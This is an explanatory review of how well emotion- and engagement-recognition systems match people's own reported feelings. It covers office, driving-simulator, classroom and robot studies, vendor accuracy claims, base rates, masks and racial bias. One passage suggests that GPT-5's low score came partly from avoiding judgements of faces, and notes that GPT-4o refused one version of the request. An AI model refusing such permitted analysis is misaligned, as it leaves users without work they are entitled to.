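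Sometimes a model fails completely on new material. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, tried PAtt-lite, a model whose developers had reported state-of-the-art results on several datasets. When the researchers recorded themselves on a webcam pulling very exaggerated faces, PAtt-lite labelled every one "neutral", so they used a different model for their experiment. A shopkeeper who buys a finished product may never run such a test.

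### What "human-expert-level" measures

Schuhmann and colleagues built a model alongside EmoNet-Face, their set of AI-generated faces, and it reached what they call human-expert-level performance. They measured this by agreement, which doesn't show how often the model is right. From the experts' ratings, which ran from 0 to 7, they computed *weighted kappa*, which compares two sets of scores, penalises large differences more than small ones and corrects for chance agreement.

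Agreement between pairs of human experts averaged 0.20 out of 1. The model's agreement with the experts differed from this by 0.019, which was not statistically significant. The model therefore agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with one another, which was only a little. Schuhmann and colleagues describe 0.20 as moderate agreement, although on a widely used scale moderate agreement begins above 0.40.

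The new model still clearly beat a commercial competitor, which agreed with the experts only slightly. Low agreement among people also limits how well any model can do on this measure. However, the developers first trained the model on about 200,000 generated faces labelled by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than by people, and then refined it on about 20,000 faces with human labels.

### General-purpose models

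A shopkeeper can now get an emotion readout without specialised software, because general-purpose AI models accept images and will often answer questions about a face. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on 11,072 faces from the test sets of four existing datasets, including RAF-DB, FERPlus and AffectNet. For each face, the models chose from a list of seven or eight emotions, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the label observers had given that face.

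Among the general models, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 61.6%. InternVL3-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 60.6%, higher than the version with about ten times as many parameters. Most models did well on happy faces, but almost all failed on contempt. A 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained specifically for expressions outperformed the general ones. The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) reports that general models also trail specialised ones on video, and that tuning a model for emotion narrows the gap.

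GPT-5 scored 23%, mainly because it often answered "neutral". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to blurry pictures, but that explanation seems incomplete, because GPT-5 also scored 23% on RAF-DB, where several other models exceeded 70% on the same images. A tendency to avoid judging strangers' faces may be part of the reason. In the EmoNet-Face tests, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rejected one of the two versions of the request. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5 could recognize expressions, though it does measure the accuracy a user with that prompt would have gotten.

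All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. The more important gap is that a search in December 2026 found no tests comparing a general-purpose model's reading of a face with the person's own account of their feelings.

### What office workers said they felt

Kaur and colleagues recruited 15 people, nine women and six men, at a large technology company. Most had research-focused jobs. For one day with few or no meetings, each worked in front of a webcam while software estimated seven emotions plus "neutral" from their face. The software also logged mouse and keyboard activity, open windows and the distance between face and screen. The participants kept a diary and, about every 30 minutes, wrote down how they felt.

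The diaries contained words such as "enthusiastic" and "irritated", which didn't correspond exactly to the software's categories, so the researchers sorted both the words and the readouts into positive, negative and neutral. They counted surprise as positive. The interviews supported this choice for this group, but it would not hold everywhere. The researchers then compared each diary entry with the readout for the nearest five minutes. They had both kinds of data for 215 entries.

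For 11 of the 15 people, "neutral" was the top label in every five-minute interval of the day. The researchers looked for finer signals, but the readouts initially matched 35.4% of the diary entries. Random guessing would have matched about a third, because the three kinds of feeling were spread fairly evenly across the diaries. The most common serious error was a neutral or negative readout for someone who reported feeling good.

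The team tried to improve on this by looking for *spikes*, moments when an emotion's score rose above the person's own average, and by ignoring emotions that the software reported for a person nearly all day. These changes raised the match to only 36.3%. In interviews, people had described deep concentration as positive, but the software tended to label it negative. So the team then changed negative or neutral readouts to positive whenever someone was typing or clicking more than usual and leaning towards the screen, which raised the match to 58.6%.

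That was the best result in the study, but it probably overstates the method's accuracy. The team devised the rule after talking to these participants and tested it on the same 215 entries, not on new people. The rule also lowered the original measure's match from 35.4% to 30.2%. Still, the improvement suggests that knowing what someone is doing can help more than further analysis of the face.

The individual mistakes had ordinary causes. One participant yawned, and the software read surprise. Another glanced sideways at people passing the office, which the software may have read as "contempt". P5, a short participant who sat far from the screen and looked up at it, got a lot of "anger" readings. P5 could see why, and added that "even my friends tell me I look angry when I'm working", so the readings matched how P5 looked to friends but not how P5 felt.

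The day after the recording, the researchers showed participants charts of their readouts overlaid with their diary entries. The participants judged 183 of the same 215 points (85%) to be accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the 35.4% match rate unless they were answering a different question. Their judgments covered the activity log as well as the emotion labels, and many seem to have judged whether a label fitted their face rather than their mood. They had also expected the software to do badly, so its successes may have impressed them. A customer satisfaction survey could produce a similar score for a product that rarely matches what people write down at the time.

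People also make mistakes when reporting their own emotions. The software recorded several spikes of surprise for a participant who had found an unexpectedly useful paper and forgotten to put it in the diary. Another participant had left out feeling very happy after a meeting. Kaur and colleagues therefore treat the diary as a second signal rather than the truth, and diary errors may explain a few mismatches. But forgetfulness can't easily explain agreement close to chance. The larger uncertainty is whether the figure would hold for other people and places, since the study tested one program on 15 office workers for one day.

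### What passengers felt in a simulated car

In the driving study by van Elburg and colleagues, 32 people sat in a simulator on a moving platform, as passengers in a car that appeared to drive itself. They turned a knob throughout the ride to rate their comfort from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable), which avoided the half-hour gaps between diary entries. The car drove either calmly or more aggressively, and in some runs a pedestrian crossed the road in front of it. Each person experienced every combination twice.

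The knob ratings fell clearly when the car cornered and braked, and fell furthest when the car, driving aggressively, encountered the pedestrian. The researchers ran the emotion software only on that condition because faces were most likely to react then. They analysed 24 of the 32 people and excluded the other eight because their ratings were inconsistent or the software could not read their faces reliably, for reasons that included glasses, a lowered head and skin tone.

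The software rated 15 of the 24 people "neutral" throughout. Happy was the dominant expression for eight of the other nine, and fear was dominant for nobody. The researchers watched the videos and found that the software had not missed any visible reaction, so it did well at the narrower task of detecting expressions. The faces showed little of the discomfort that the same people were reporting by hand, as one would expect from the weak average correlation between feeling and expression.

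The happy readouts may have been right when they appeared. Most came after the pedestrian had crossed, when the comfort ratings were recovering, and people do smile with relief. The readouts would then be accurate about the end of the event but useless as a warning during it. Facial reactions also faded with repetition. Only one person showed the same expression as intensely the second time, although the knob ratings stayed fairly consistent.

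The camera had a poor view of participants' faces because they wore eye-tracking glasses, the room was dim, and the webcam looked down on them from above the monitor. Participants also knew that no car could hit anyone, and a person can dislike a sharp corner without being afraid, so the absence of "fear" labels may be partly correct. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a face reader can miss discomfort than that it can miss fear. Van Elburg and colleagues cite two earlier driving studies that also detected no fear, one of which had only eight participants.

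### What voice, words and the body add

A system might be more accurate if it could hear people as well as see them. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models that used speech and text, without faces. They trained the models on observers' labels for podcast clips, then tested how well they predicted other speakers' ratings of their own emotions. Part of the test used 273 monologues whose speakers rated their feelings straight afterwards.

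The measure was the *concordance correlation coefficient*, which is like a correlation but also penalizes scores that are consistently too high or too low. The models reached about 0.3 for valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and close to zero for activation (arousal). One audio model scored 0.48 for activation with observers' labels as the ground truth, but only 0.03 with the speakers' own ratings.

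The models could hardly have done much better, because the observers were no better at judging the speakers' activation. The observers' labels had a concordance of about −0.04 with the speakers' self-reports, and a model that reproduced those labels perfectly would have made the same errors.

Words helped most when the subject mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate the personal significance of each passage from 1 to 5. The best predictions of valence reached 0.7 to 0.8 on the most significant passages, but fell to around zero on trivial ones in the monologues. The higher figure is the best result against self-report in any of these studies, though the same model rated significance and made the strongest predictions, and no psychologist checked its ratings. People who talk at length about something important usually reveal how they feel about it, but a stranger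 passing a shop screen normally says nothing to it.

Systems that combine signals also have to handle conflicts between them. Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, ran separate models for face, voice and text on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. All three models gave the same label for only 4.18% of the utterances. Three programs guessing at random among seven labels would agree about 2% of the time. The models were off-the-shelf and had not been tuned for these recordings, so better ones would presumably agree more often. Even so, the human annotators all agreed on only about a fifth of the utterances.

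Agreement between the signals doesn't guarantee an accurate reading either. In one scene, an actor with an exaggerated smile says in a calm voice, "It's a nice day. Why are we arguing?" All three models labelled the scene happy, but the annotators, who could follow the argument, chose anger or frustration.

Signals from the rest of the body can add information, but mostly require sensors that a passer-by would notice. In the driving study, a neural network predicted comfort from skin conductance alone, measured with electrodes on the fingers. When tested on people it had not been trained on, its predictions had a statistically significant correlation with the comfort ratings of 11 out of 14. Skin conductance also reacts similarly to fear, motion sickness and mental effort, so a change in it does not identify the cause. The car's movements predicted discomfort better than skin conductance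 did, so information about the situation was again more useful than information about the person.

### Reading a vendor's accuracy figure

Suppose the company behind the shop screen advertises its readouts as "87% accurate". The shopkeeper first needs to know what the readouts matched 87% of the time. If they matched the labels that crowd workers gave to photographs, the figure is about perceived emotion, and the company has not yet provided any evidence about what customers feel.

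The company should also compare its figure with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. One of the earlier driving studies classified 31,180 images and labelled 94.3% of them neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would match those labels 94.3% of the time. The company should state how many labels the system could choose from and how common each one was in the test. For each label, it should also report what share of the people in that state the system identified and how often the label was correct when the system used it. For happiness, AFFDEX's results on these two measures were 94% and 36%. The second would change in a shop with a different mix of moods.

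A model can score more than 40 percentage points higher on the dataset it was trained on than on another one, as POSTER++ did. The company should therefore say whether the test faces were posed, where the pictures came from, and which version of the software it tested. It should also count the faces that the system couldn't read. The driving researchers reasonably left such faces out for their purposes, but doing so for a commercial product would make it look more dependable than its users will find it.

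Finally, anyone reporting an accuracy figure should state what counts as one answer from the system. A system can be scored on single frames, on an average over two minutes or on one answer per visitor, and these can give different results for the same video. To support the claim that the screen detects frustrated customers, the company would have to ask people in shops what they were feeling when the camera read them, and report how often they said "frustrated".

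## Can a camera tell that someone is frustrated or engaged?

A system that reports happiness can at least look for a smile, although people also smile for other reasons. Frustration and engagement are harder to detect. Neither is one of Ekman's six emotions, and researchers don't agree on an expression for either. Both also depend on what the person is trying to do. *The Frustrometer* (Ellemose, Wanner and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition of frustration as "irritable distress after a wish collided with an unyielding reality", and engagement is always in some activity. A camera that films only the face doesn't record the wish or the activity.

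Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overt Reactions*, had to rely on events to separate frustration from surprise and confusion. They put 30 people in a simulated self-driving car that mishandled their requests for music. The car played an artist with a very similar name to the one requested to cause surprise, and a completely unrelated artist to cause confusion. To cause frustration, it refused the request and kept tuning to stations such as the weather channel. After each event, the team asked participants whether the car's behaviour had been unexpected, confusing or frustrating. By the team's definitions, frustration differs from confusion in that something blocks the passenger's goal, but a passenger might well lower her brows in either case.

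### Smiling at a broken web form

*Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) compared acted and real frustration. For the acted frustration, 15 employees of a large company described one of their most frustrating experiences to a webcam and were encouraged to show the frustration in their face and voice.

For the real version, 27 graduate students believed they were testing a web form. The form rejected their answers, for instance because the date was in the wrong format, though it had never specified one. It displayed a large timer and a made-up claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. It then showed them nearly impossible CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to block bots, and rejected whatever they typed. Finally, it asked them to explain to the camera why they had been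 slower than almost everyone else. Afterwards they watched a video of a laughing baby and told a funny story of their own.

Close to 90% of the people acting frustration did not smile, but close to 90% of those who were really frustrated did, even though they reported significant frustration. In the same study, the best version of software trained to distinguish frustration, delight and a neutral state using face and voice got 88% of the acted clips right but only 48% of the real ones. Always answering "neutral" would have got 38% of the real clips right.

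The actors and the students were different people, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between acted and real frustration. Some of the students' smiles were also brief and came only at the start of a complaint. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the students were being polite or coping with a bad situation, and that people can behave as if they had an audience even when alone. Software that relies on raised lip corners to detect happiness, as AFFDEX largely does, would probably have labelled many of the students happy.

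The team then tested whether people could tell the two kinds of smile apart. Ten judges watched 34 silent clips, 20 of people smiling at the form and 14 of people smiling at the baby. They correctly labelled 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. Hoque and colleagues call the 54% below chance, because 59% of the clips showed frustrated smiles. This slightly understates the judges' ability to see a difference, since they called 84% of the delighted smiles delighted but only 46% of the frustrated ones. They erred mainly by assuming that a smiling person was happy.

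The best classifier got 92% right, including every frustrated smile. It used the strength of the smile from second to second, and the most useful clue was how the smile grew, since delighted smiles tended to build gradually. This is good evidence that timing contains information that a single frame doesn't. The 92% figure is less reliable. The 34 clips came from at most 27 people, and the team held back one clip at a time for testing, so some people must have appeared in both the training and test material. The delighted smiles also lasted nearly twice as long on average (13.8 seconds against 7.5), and the team prepared the data in a way that let this classifier use clip length. It may have partly learned to distinguish watching a funny video from filling in a form.

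Later research supports the finding that frustrated people smile. In a driving-simulator study cited by Ngo and colleagues, Ihme and colleagues frustrated drivers with traffic and red lights during a parcel delivery, then coded their faces by hand. The researchers linked frustration to movements around the mouth, including pressed lips, which the woman in the shop also had, and the raised lip corners of a smile.

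Researchers have few examples for training a frustration detector. The best-known public source is probably *DAiSEE* (Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2016), which contains 9,068 ten-second webcam clips of students watching videos, labelled for frustration, boredom, confusion and engagement. Only 433 of the clips are labelled as high or very high frustration. The first models scored between 73.5% and 79.1% on the frustration label, but always answering "very low" would do about as well, because 77% of the clips have that label.

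### What an engagement score measures

Engagement software mostly looks at where people point their heads and eyes. Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, list gaze, posture, facial expression and distractions as the usual cues. The face seems to add little. They report results for a model on EngageNet, a set of about 11,300 clips of people using a learning website. From head pose alone, the model matched 68.9% of the labels. From facial action units alone it matched 66.3%, and when it had both, the score fell to 65.1%. (MorphCast's engagement score measures arousal instead.)

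In DAiSEE, observers supplied the labels. Gupta and colleagues filmed 112 students aged 18 to 30 in dorm rooms, libraries and crowded labs, and ten crowd workers voted on each clip. The scale had four levels, from "very low" to "very high", with no neutral option, because workers in early trials had picked "neutral" whenever they were unsure. Psychologists labelled a subset of the clips, and the team dropped workers whose labels differed too much from the psychologists'. The final labels matched the psychologists' for 70% of the clips.

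Observers rated engagement as high or very high in 94% of the clips and as very low in only 61 clips. They also rated women as more engaged than men on average. Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* that the women may really have been more engaged or the observers may have been biased, and that the data may not show which.

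Gupta and colleagues report that one model was 94.6% accurate when it only had to classify students as engaged or not. Always answering "engaged" would have been about 94.3% accurate, because that share of the labels was "engaged".

### How accurate engagement scores are now

*PriorNet* (Vedernikov, 2026) reports the highest scores among comparable published results on four datasets. Observers labeled two of the datasets, and the people in the videos labeled the other two.

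| Dataset | Who judged engagement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DAiSEE | Crowd workers | 69.1% accuracy |
| EngageNet | Three experts per clip | 73.6% accuracy |
| DREAMS | The 32 viewers themselves | 0.515 weighted F1 |
| PAFE | The 15 students themselves | 0.780 weighted F1 |

Always answering "high" on DAiSEE would score about 49%, so the model has learned something about how observers judge these clips. But people don't agree very closely about such clips either. When Vedernikov and colleagues asked ten experienced annotators to rate 50 EngageNet clips, the annotators matched the official label 46% of the time and came within one level of it 89% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, always answering "engaged", the second-highest level, would come within one level of every label except "not engaged".

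The model's 73.6% is well above the annotators' 46%, though it comes from a different and larger set of clips. The most likely explanation is that the model learned the habits of EngageNet's own experts from thousands of examples, since it would be surprising if it could detect engagement that ten experienced people couldn't.

Agreement improves when annotators only have to say what a person is doing. In *OPEN* (2025), a dataset of older patients in virtual rehabilitation, three annotators judged whether each patient was on task, and also whether the patient seemed bored, calm, confused or motivated. Their agreement was 0.84 for the first judgment and 0.57 for the second, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect. (On another coefficient the gap was smaller, 0.83 against 0.71.)

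The self-report datasets are the better test of what people experience, and their results are mixed. In both, researchers interrupted viewers every 40 seconds to ask about their engagement or attention. PAFE used the simpler question, whether the student was focused on an online lecture, and a score of 0.780 suggests that wandering attention leaves visible signs. But according to Vedernikov and colleagues, experts also reviewed PAFE's self-reports to remove "drowsy mismatches", which presumably excluded some students whose faces and answers disagreed. Those cases matter most here. The score for DREAMS, which relied entirely on self-ratings, was much lower, at 0.515. None of the four datasets uses labels based on what students learned.

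### The daydreamer and the listener who looks away

Judged by head pose and gaze, a student who stares at a lecture video while planning dinner would seem more engaged than one who looks at the ceiling to think through the lecturer's last point. Thiering and colleagues describe a DAiSEE clip labelled as very low engagement. They consider the label correct because the student spends much of the ten seconds looking away from the screen. They may well be right, but nobody asked the student whether they were engaged. Observers can also mistake a daydreamer for an engaged student, and a model that agreed with them would be scored as correct.

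Affdex, an older commercial program, also made clear errors. When Gupta and colleagues ran it on their videos, it rated one student as fully engaged whom psychologists had judged disengaged, and scored another at zero for engagement whom they had judged engaged. It could report attention even when a student's eyes were closed. These examples don't show how often the software made such errors.

Frames in which the software can't find a face, for example because someone has turned their head, can still be useful. Many systems discard these frames. Vedernikov's model puts a blank frame in their place, and this change alone raised accuracy on EngageNet from 68.9% to 71.2%. Vedernikov does not assume that a missing face means a lack of interest, since the software can also lose a face when the lighting is poor or someone moves partly out of view. The gain shows only that missing faces help predict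 the labels that observers give.

In the shop, the woman turns from the advertising screen to the price tag on the rice. The advertiser might reasonably want to know that she stopped looking at the screen, and a report saying so would be correct. But it would be wrong to report that she was "disengaged", because she is concentrating hard on the rice.

### Calm people who looked angry to the software

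Concentration also interferes with emotion labeling. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 22 to 90 talked to a small humanoid robot about subjects such as animals and family. Each person had two conversations of about five minutes and reported what they had felt after each one. One program classified their facial expressions, and a language model inferred their emotions from their words.

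The users mostly enjoyed themselves. The feelings they reported most often were happiness (14 times), calm (9) and attention (8), and they rated their satisfaction at just over 4 out of 5. The face program reported disgust 14 times and anger 11 times, together 62.5% of its readings. It labelled five of the eight users who reported attention as disgusted.

The software's readings matched people's self-reports in 5 of 21 conversations (23.8%), excluding feelings it had no label for. Random guessing would have matched three or four. Dragut and colleagues attribute the errors to a "poker face" effect, in which people looked serious because talking to a machine felt like a task, and the software misclassified calm satisfaction as emotional flatness or hostility.

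This explanation is plausible, but it probably understates the software's part in the errors. Judging from the published figures, the software chose among six emotions and had no "neutral" option, so it had to assign an emotion to every serious face. A program with a neutral label might have mistakenly called these faces neutral, as in the automated-driving simulator, where most of the passengers' faces were classified as neutral throughout. Dragut and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory may also have made people more serious than they would be at home.

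The language model did better, matching 45% of the self-reports. It recognised 12 of the 14 happy users, though the robot had steered all 20 second conversations towards happiness, which must have helped. It recognised only one of the eight attentive users, so it was little use for detecting engagement. It also sometimes mistook a past feeling for a present one, so someone who described having once been scared could be classified as scared.

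### What would make the labels more reliable

A program that could detect when its user was stuck could offer help at the right moment, without interrupting someone who was only thinking. Ellemose and colleagues set out to build such a detector. They had 14 students answer 15 questions about films using interactive charts, while sensors recorded their gaze, pupils, heart rate, skin conductance, head position and mouse movements. Six very easy tasks at the start provided a baseline for each student's bodily signals.

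Their model was about 70% accurate at telling whether a student was stuck, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the useful information came from the eyes and the mouse, with mouse movements the best single source. Heart rate, skin conductance and head position contributed little. In Kaur and colleagues' study of office workers, activity at the computer was also the most helpful addition.

But a person can be stuck without being frustrated. Ellemose and colleagues describe a range from "comfortably stuck", when a person may enjoy the challenge, to "truly stuck", when they may give up. The woman working out a price per kilo could be comfortably stuck. The experimenters also marked the stuck periods, so the 70% measures agreement with an observer.

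Timing also helps, though not for every label. Among the first models that Gupta and colleagues tried on DAiSEE, the best at recognising engagement analysed sequences of frames and scored 57.9%, while one that classified frames individually scored 47.1%. The sequence model did worse on frustration, at 73.5% against 78.3%, but those scores aren't very informative because so few clips showed frustration.

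A camera facing strangers has at most one of these aids, timing, and only if a shopper stays in view long enough. It has no personal baseline for her, and building one would require recognising her on later visits, which means identifying people as well as reading their expressions. It has no task data, because she isn't using a mouse and hasn't told the shop what she wants. It may have some context, such as which shelf she is facing or how long the queue is, but knowing that she is facing the rice doesn't show whether she is annoyed by the price or calculating it.

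A self-checkout till that has rejected the same packet three times has better evidence of frustration than a camera would, because it has a record of what the customer is trying to do and what is stopping them. It could use that record alone to call an assistant.

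## What makes misreadings more likely in public places, and for whom?

Most of the tests described so far had one cooperative person sitting fairly close to a camera. The woman in the shop is further away, looking at a price tag instead of the lens, and in view for only a few seconds. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* lists pose, lighting, partly covered faces, blur and low resolution among the field's open problems. Researchers have mostly measured their effects one at a time, often by degrading good photographs, but several can occur together in a shop.

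### Distance, angle and light

Distance matters mainly because a face farther from the camera takes up fewer pixels. Suppose the shop's camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and has a 90-degree field of view, so the width it covers is twice the distance from the camera. At 3 metres the picture spans 6 metres, or 320 pixels per metre, so a face 15 centimetres wide is 48 pixels wide in the picture. At 6 metres the same face is 24 pixels wide.

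Software can sometimes read an obvious expression from a face only 48 pixels across. *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition Using Features of Salient Facial Patches* (2015) reports at least 82% accuracy on posed laboratory faces shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels, though shrunken studio photographs lack the motion blur of a real passer-by. There is less evidence about smaller faces. Models trained on other datasets did badly on the ExpW dataset, which includes faces only 23 pixels across, but its labels also differ from those of the other datasets, so face size may not explain the result. The working distance can be short in practice. *Emotion Detection and Music Recommendation System* (2025) describes a small prototype that worked best when the user was within 2 feet 6 inches (76 cm) of the camera.

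Poor images may also skew errors towards anger. Jamróz and colleagues cite research in which people judging ambiguous or low-quality images tended to see anger rather than happiness. A classifier trained on labels from such people could learn the same tendency.

The effect of camera angle depends on the program. In *Viewpoint Robustness of Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* (2021), 12 Japanese people copied photographs of six emotional expressions while cameras filmed them from the front and from 15, 30 and 45 degrees to the side. The researchers compared each program's action units with those of human coders. FaceReader, a commercial package, performed steadily up to 30 degrees but much worse at 45, where it failed to process 12 of the 72 images. An earlier version of OpenFace got gradually worse as the angle increased. Py-Feat, another free toolkit, performed equally well at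 every angle but was less accurate overall.

Detectors have improved somewhat, since *Deep Learning for Facial Action Unit Detection Under Large Head Poses* describes older ones as seriously degraded beyond 15 to 20 degrees. But these tests covered only faces turned sideways, whereas the shop's camera points down from above a screen at a woman who is also looking down.

Lighting seems to matter less than it used to. *Py-Feat* reports that when test photographs were darkened or brightened, most of the toolkit's deep-learning components still worked fairly well. Components that used an older method, based on the pattern of edges in the image, were affected much more.

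### Covered faces

Covering part of the face has a much larger effect. Abate, Cimmino and colleagues (2022), in *The limitations for expression recognition in computer vision introduced by facial masks*, digitally added masks, or a black bar across the eyes, to photographs from standard datasets. These are the results for their most accurate model, on RAF-DB:

| Test faces | Trained on uncovered faces | Retrained on faces covered the same way |
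|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 90.4% | – |
| Masked | 45.5% | 82.3% |
| Eyes covered | 74.3% | 84.3% |

Retraining recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost to masks. Most of the loss therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with masks, not from the missing information. A shopkeeper would need to know whether the vendor had done this retraining. (The black bar is only a rough substitute for dark glasses, and clear lenses hide much less.)

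Masks also interfere with the earlier steps of detecting a face and locating its landmarks. According to *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance* (2022), masks lowered the accuracy of two face detectors by 21 and 24 percentage points and made landmark errors roughly two to three times as large.

People find masked faces harder to read too. *Face masks impair facial emotion recognition and induce specific emotion confusions* (Rinck, Primbs and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which viewers identified 88% of posed expressions on uncovered faces and 68% on masked ones, with no significant loss for anger. *How facial masks alter the interaction of gaze direction, head orientation* reports a loss of about 15% for anger and 30% for sadness, so the findings conflict on whether masks make anger harder to recognize.

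Which emotions a system misreads depends partly on which part of the face is covered. In the Py-Feat tests, covering the eyes mainly harmed the detection of anger, fear, sadness and surprise, while covering the mouth harmed the detection of happiness, disgust and neutral expressions. A shop's readouts could therefore have different errors on sunny days, when more customers wear sunglasses, than in flu season, when more wear masks.

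### A few seconds with a stranger

Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses 3 metres of floor in about two seconds. The camera may capture 20 to 60 frames in that time, but they are nearly identical and could all show the same yawn. A short view can also cut off the movements that distinguish similar expressions, such as frustrated and delighted smiles, which differ partly in how they grow over several seconds.

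The camera's readouts also don't take into account what the person is doing. In Kaur and colleagues' office study, adding that information improved the readouts far more than closer analysis of the face did.

It is unclear whether a personal baseline also helps, though one would expect it to, because some people's resting faces look stern. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* reports that calibrating FaceReader made no difference to its output. On posed expressions, two other programs did better without the mode that adjusts to each person. Posed expressions are usually strong, though, so this was not a good test of whether a baseline helps with a stern resting face.

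### When most flags are wrong

Even a fairly accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags, if few people are in the state it is meant to detect. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera in a station and 2% of them (the *base rate*) are angry. The system catches 70% of the angry people and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore flags 140 angry people and 980 others, so only 140 of its 1,120 flags are right. This share, 12.5%, is the system's *positive predictive value*.

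Comparing ratios gives the same answer more quickly. Before anyone is flagged, there is 1 angry person for every 49 who are not. An angry person is seven times as likely as anyone else to be flagged (70% against 10%), so the ratio of angry to non-angry people among those flagged is 7 to 49, or 1 to 7.

The same system does much better where more people are angry:

| Share of people who are angry | Correct flags per 10,000 people | Wrong flags per 10,000 people | Share of flags that are right |
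|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35 | 995 | 3% |
| 2% | 140 | 980 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 350 | 950 | 27% |
| 12.5% | 875 | 875 | 50% |
| 30% | 2,100 | 700 | 75% |
| 50% | 3,500 | 500 | 87.5% |

With these error rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when more than one person in eight is angry. A complaints desk might sometimes reach that level, but an ordinary station concourse probably doesn't.

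At a base rate of 2%, catching more angry people would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the system caught all 200, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Reducing wrong flags would help far more. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of the other passengers instead of 10%, about 59% of its flags would be correct.

Although only 12.5% of flagged people are angry, the flag has some value, because a flagged person is about six times as likely to be angry as the average passer-by. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens next. For each angry person flagged, seven people who are not angry are flagged too. Staff might offer them help they don't need, or a guard might stop and question them.

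The example's assumption that the system catches 70% of angry people is also generous. People scowl in at most about a third of episodes of anger, according to research reviewed by Barrett and colleagues. If the system caught 35% of angry people, with the same rate of wrong flags, about 7% of the people it flagged would be angry.

A "happy" label is more likely to be wrong in places where fewer people are happy. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* found that 36% of the "happy" labels from AFFDEX, a commercial product, were right when 20% of the clips were happy. If its error rates stayed the same, 90% of those labels would be right at a party where 80% of people were happy, but only 10% would be right in a waiting room where 5% were. A vendor could therefore greatly change the accuracy it reports by choosing where to run the test.

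The 10% rate of wrong flags applies to one reading per person. If errors were independent, a calm commuter who passes five such cameras would have a 41% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. But the errors probably aren't independent, since someone whose resting face resembles a scowl may set off all five cameras every morning while most other people never set off any.

### Averages over a crowd

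An operator might reply that nobody needs to know how any one person feels. A shopkeeper may only want to know whether customers are happier this week than last, and errors about individuals should cancel out in a large average.

Random errors cancel out across large numbers of passengers. In the station example, the system flags 11.2% of passengers when 2% are angry. If the share of angry people doubled to 4%, it would flag 12.4%. With 10,000 passengers a day, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two days by about half a percentage point, so the operator could probably detect the 1.2-point rise. With 500 passengers a day, chance would shift it by about 2 points, and the rise would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

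An operator who knew both error rates could estimate the true share by subtracting 10 from the percentage flagged and dividing the result by 0.6. If 11.2% are flagged, the estimate is 2%, and if 12.4% are flagged, it is 4%.

But errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Suppose low evening sun makes people squint, and the system starts wrongly flagging 12% of calm passengers instead of 10%. The share of angry people is still 2%, but the system now flags 13.2% of the crowd, a larger rise than if that share had doubled. The correction makes the problem harder to spot because it gives a precise-looking estimate that 5.3% of the crowd is angry. Counting more passengers would only make the wrong estimate more precise. AFFDEX's overuse of the label "happy" is a real example of this kind of error.

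A changing mix of visitors can also look like a changing mood. Suppose a system wrongly flags 8% of a shop's younger visitors and 16% of its older ones as angry, even though no visitor is angry that day. In the morning, when three-quarters of the visitors are older, it flags 14% of all visitors. In the afternoon, when a quarter are older, it flags 10%. The shopkeeper's chart would show the mood improving after lunch. Missing readings cause a similar problem. If the system often fails to detect masked faces, for example, the average mostly describes people without masks.

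Crowd averages work best when the operator can make a fair comparison. An advertiser could switch between two advertisements at random every few minutes, so that similar crowds see both in similar light. Most systematic errors would then affect both averages equally and would not change the difference between them. Even this fails if one advertisement has small print, because people lower their brows to read it. Comparing two shops, or June with December, is much riskier because the people, their clothing and the light may all differ.

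### Who is misread more

The best-known early result on race comes from Lauren Rhue's 2018 audit. *Not in My Face* (Mattioli and Cabitza, 2024) reports that software from Face++ and Microsoft tended to assign more negative emotions to Black basketball players than to White ones. The audit used a small set of photographs and only two racial categories, and the products it tested are now old.

Khan and Stinson (2025) examined training data as well as models in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*. They drew 761 images from AffectNet and RAF-DB, two datasets that supposedly show natural expressions, and judged 40.9% of them to be posed. They treated recognisable actors, plain backgrounds and studio lighting as signs of posing, so the figure is approximate. Only 4% of the images showed people with the darkest skin tones.

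Khan and Stinson then ran two models, one trained on each dataset, on photographs from FairFace, a collection with labels for the race that observers perceived. They sampled the results and looked at the faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. These are the shares of those faces that were actually smiling or neutral:

| Perceived race | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
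| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
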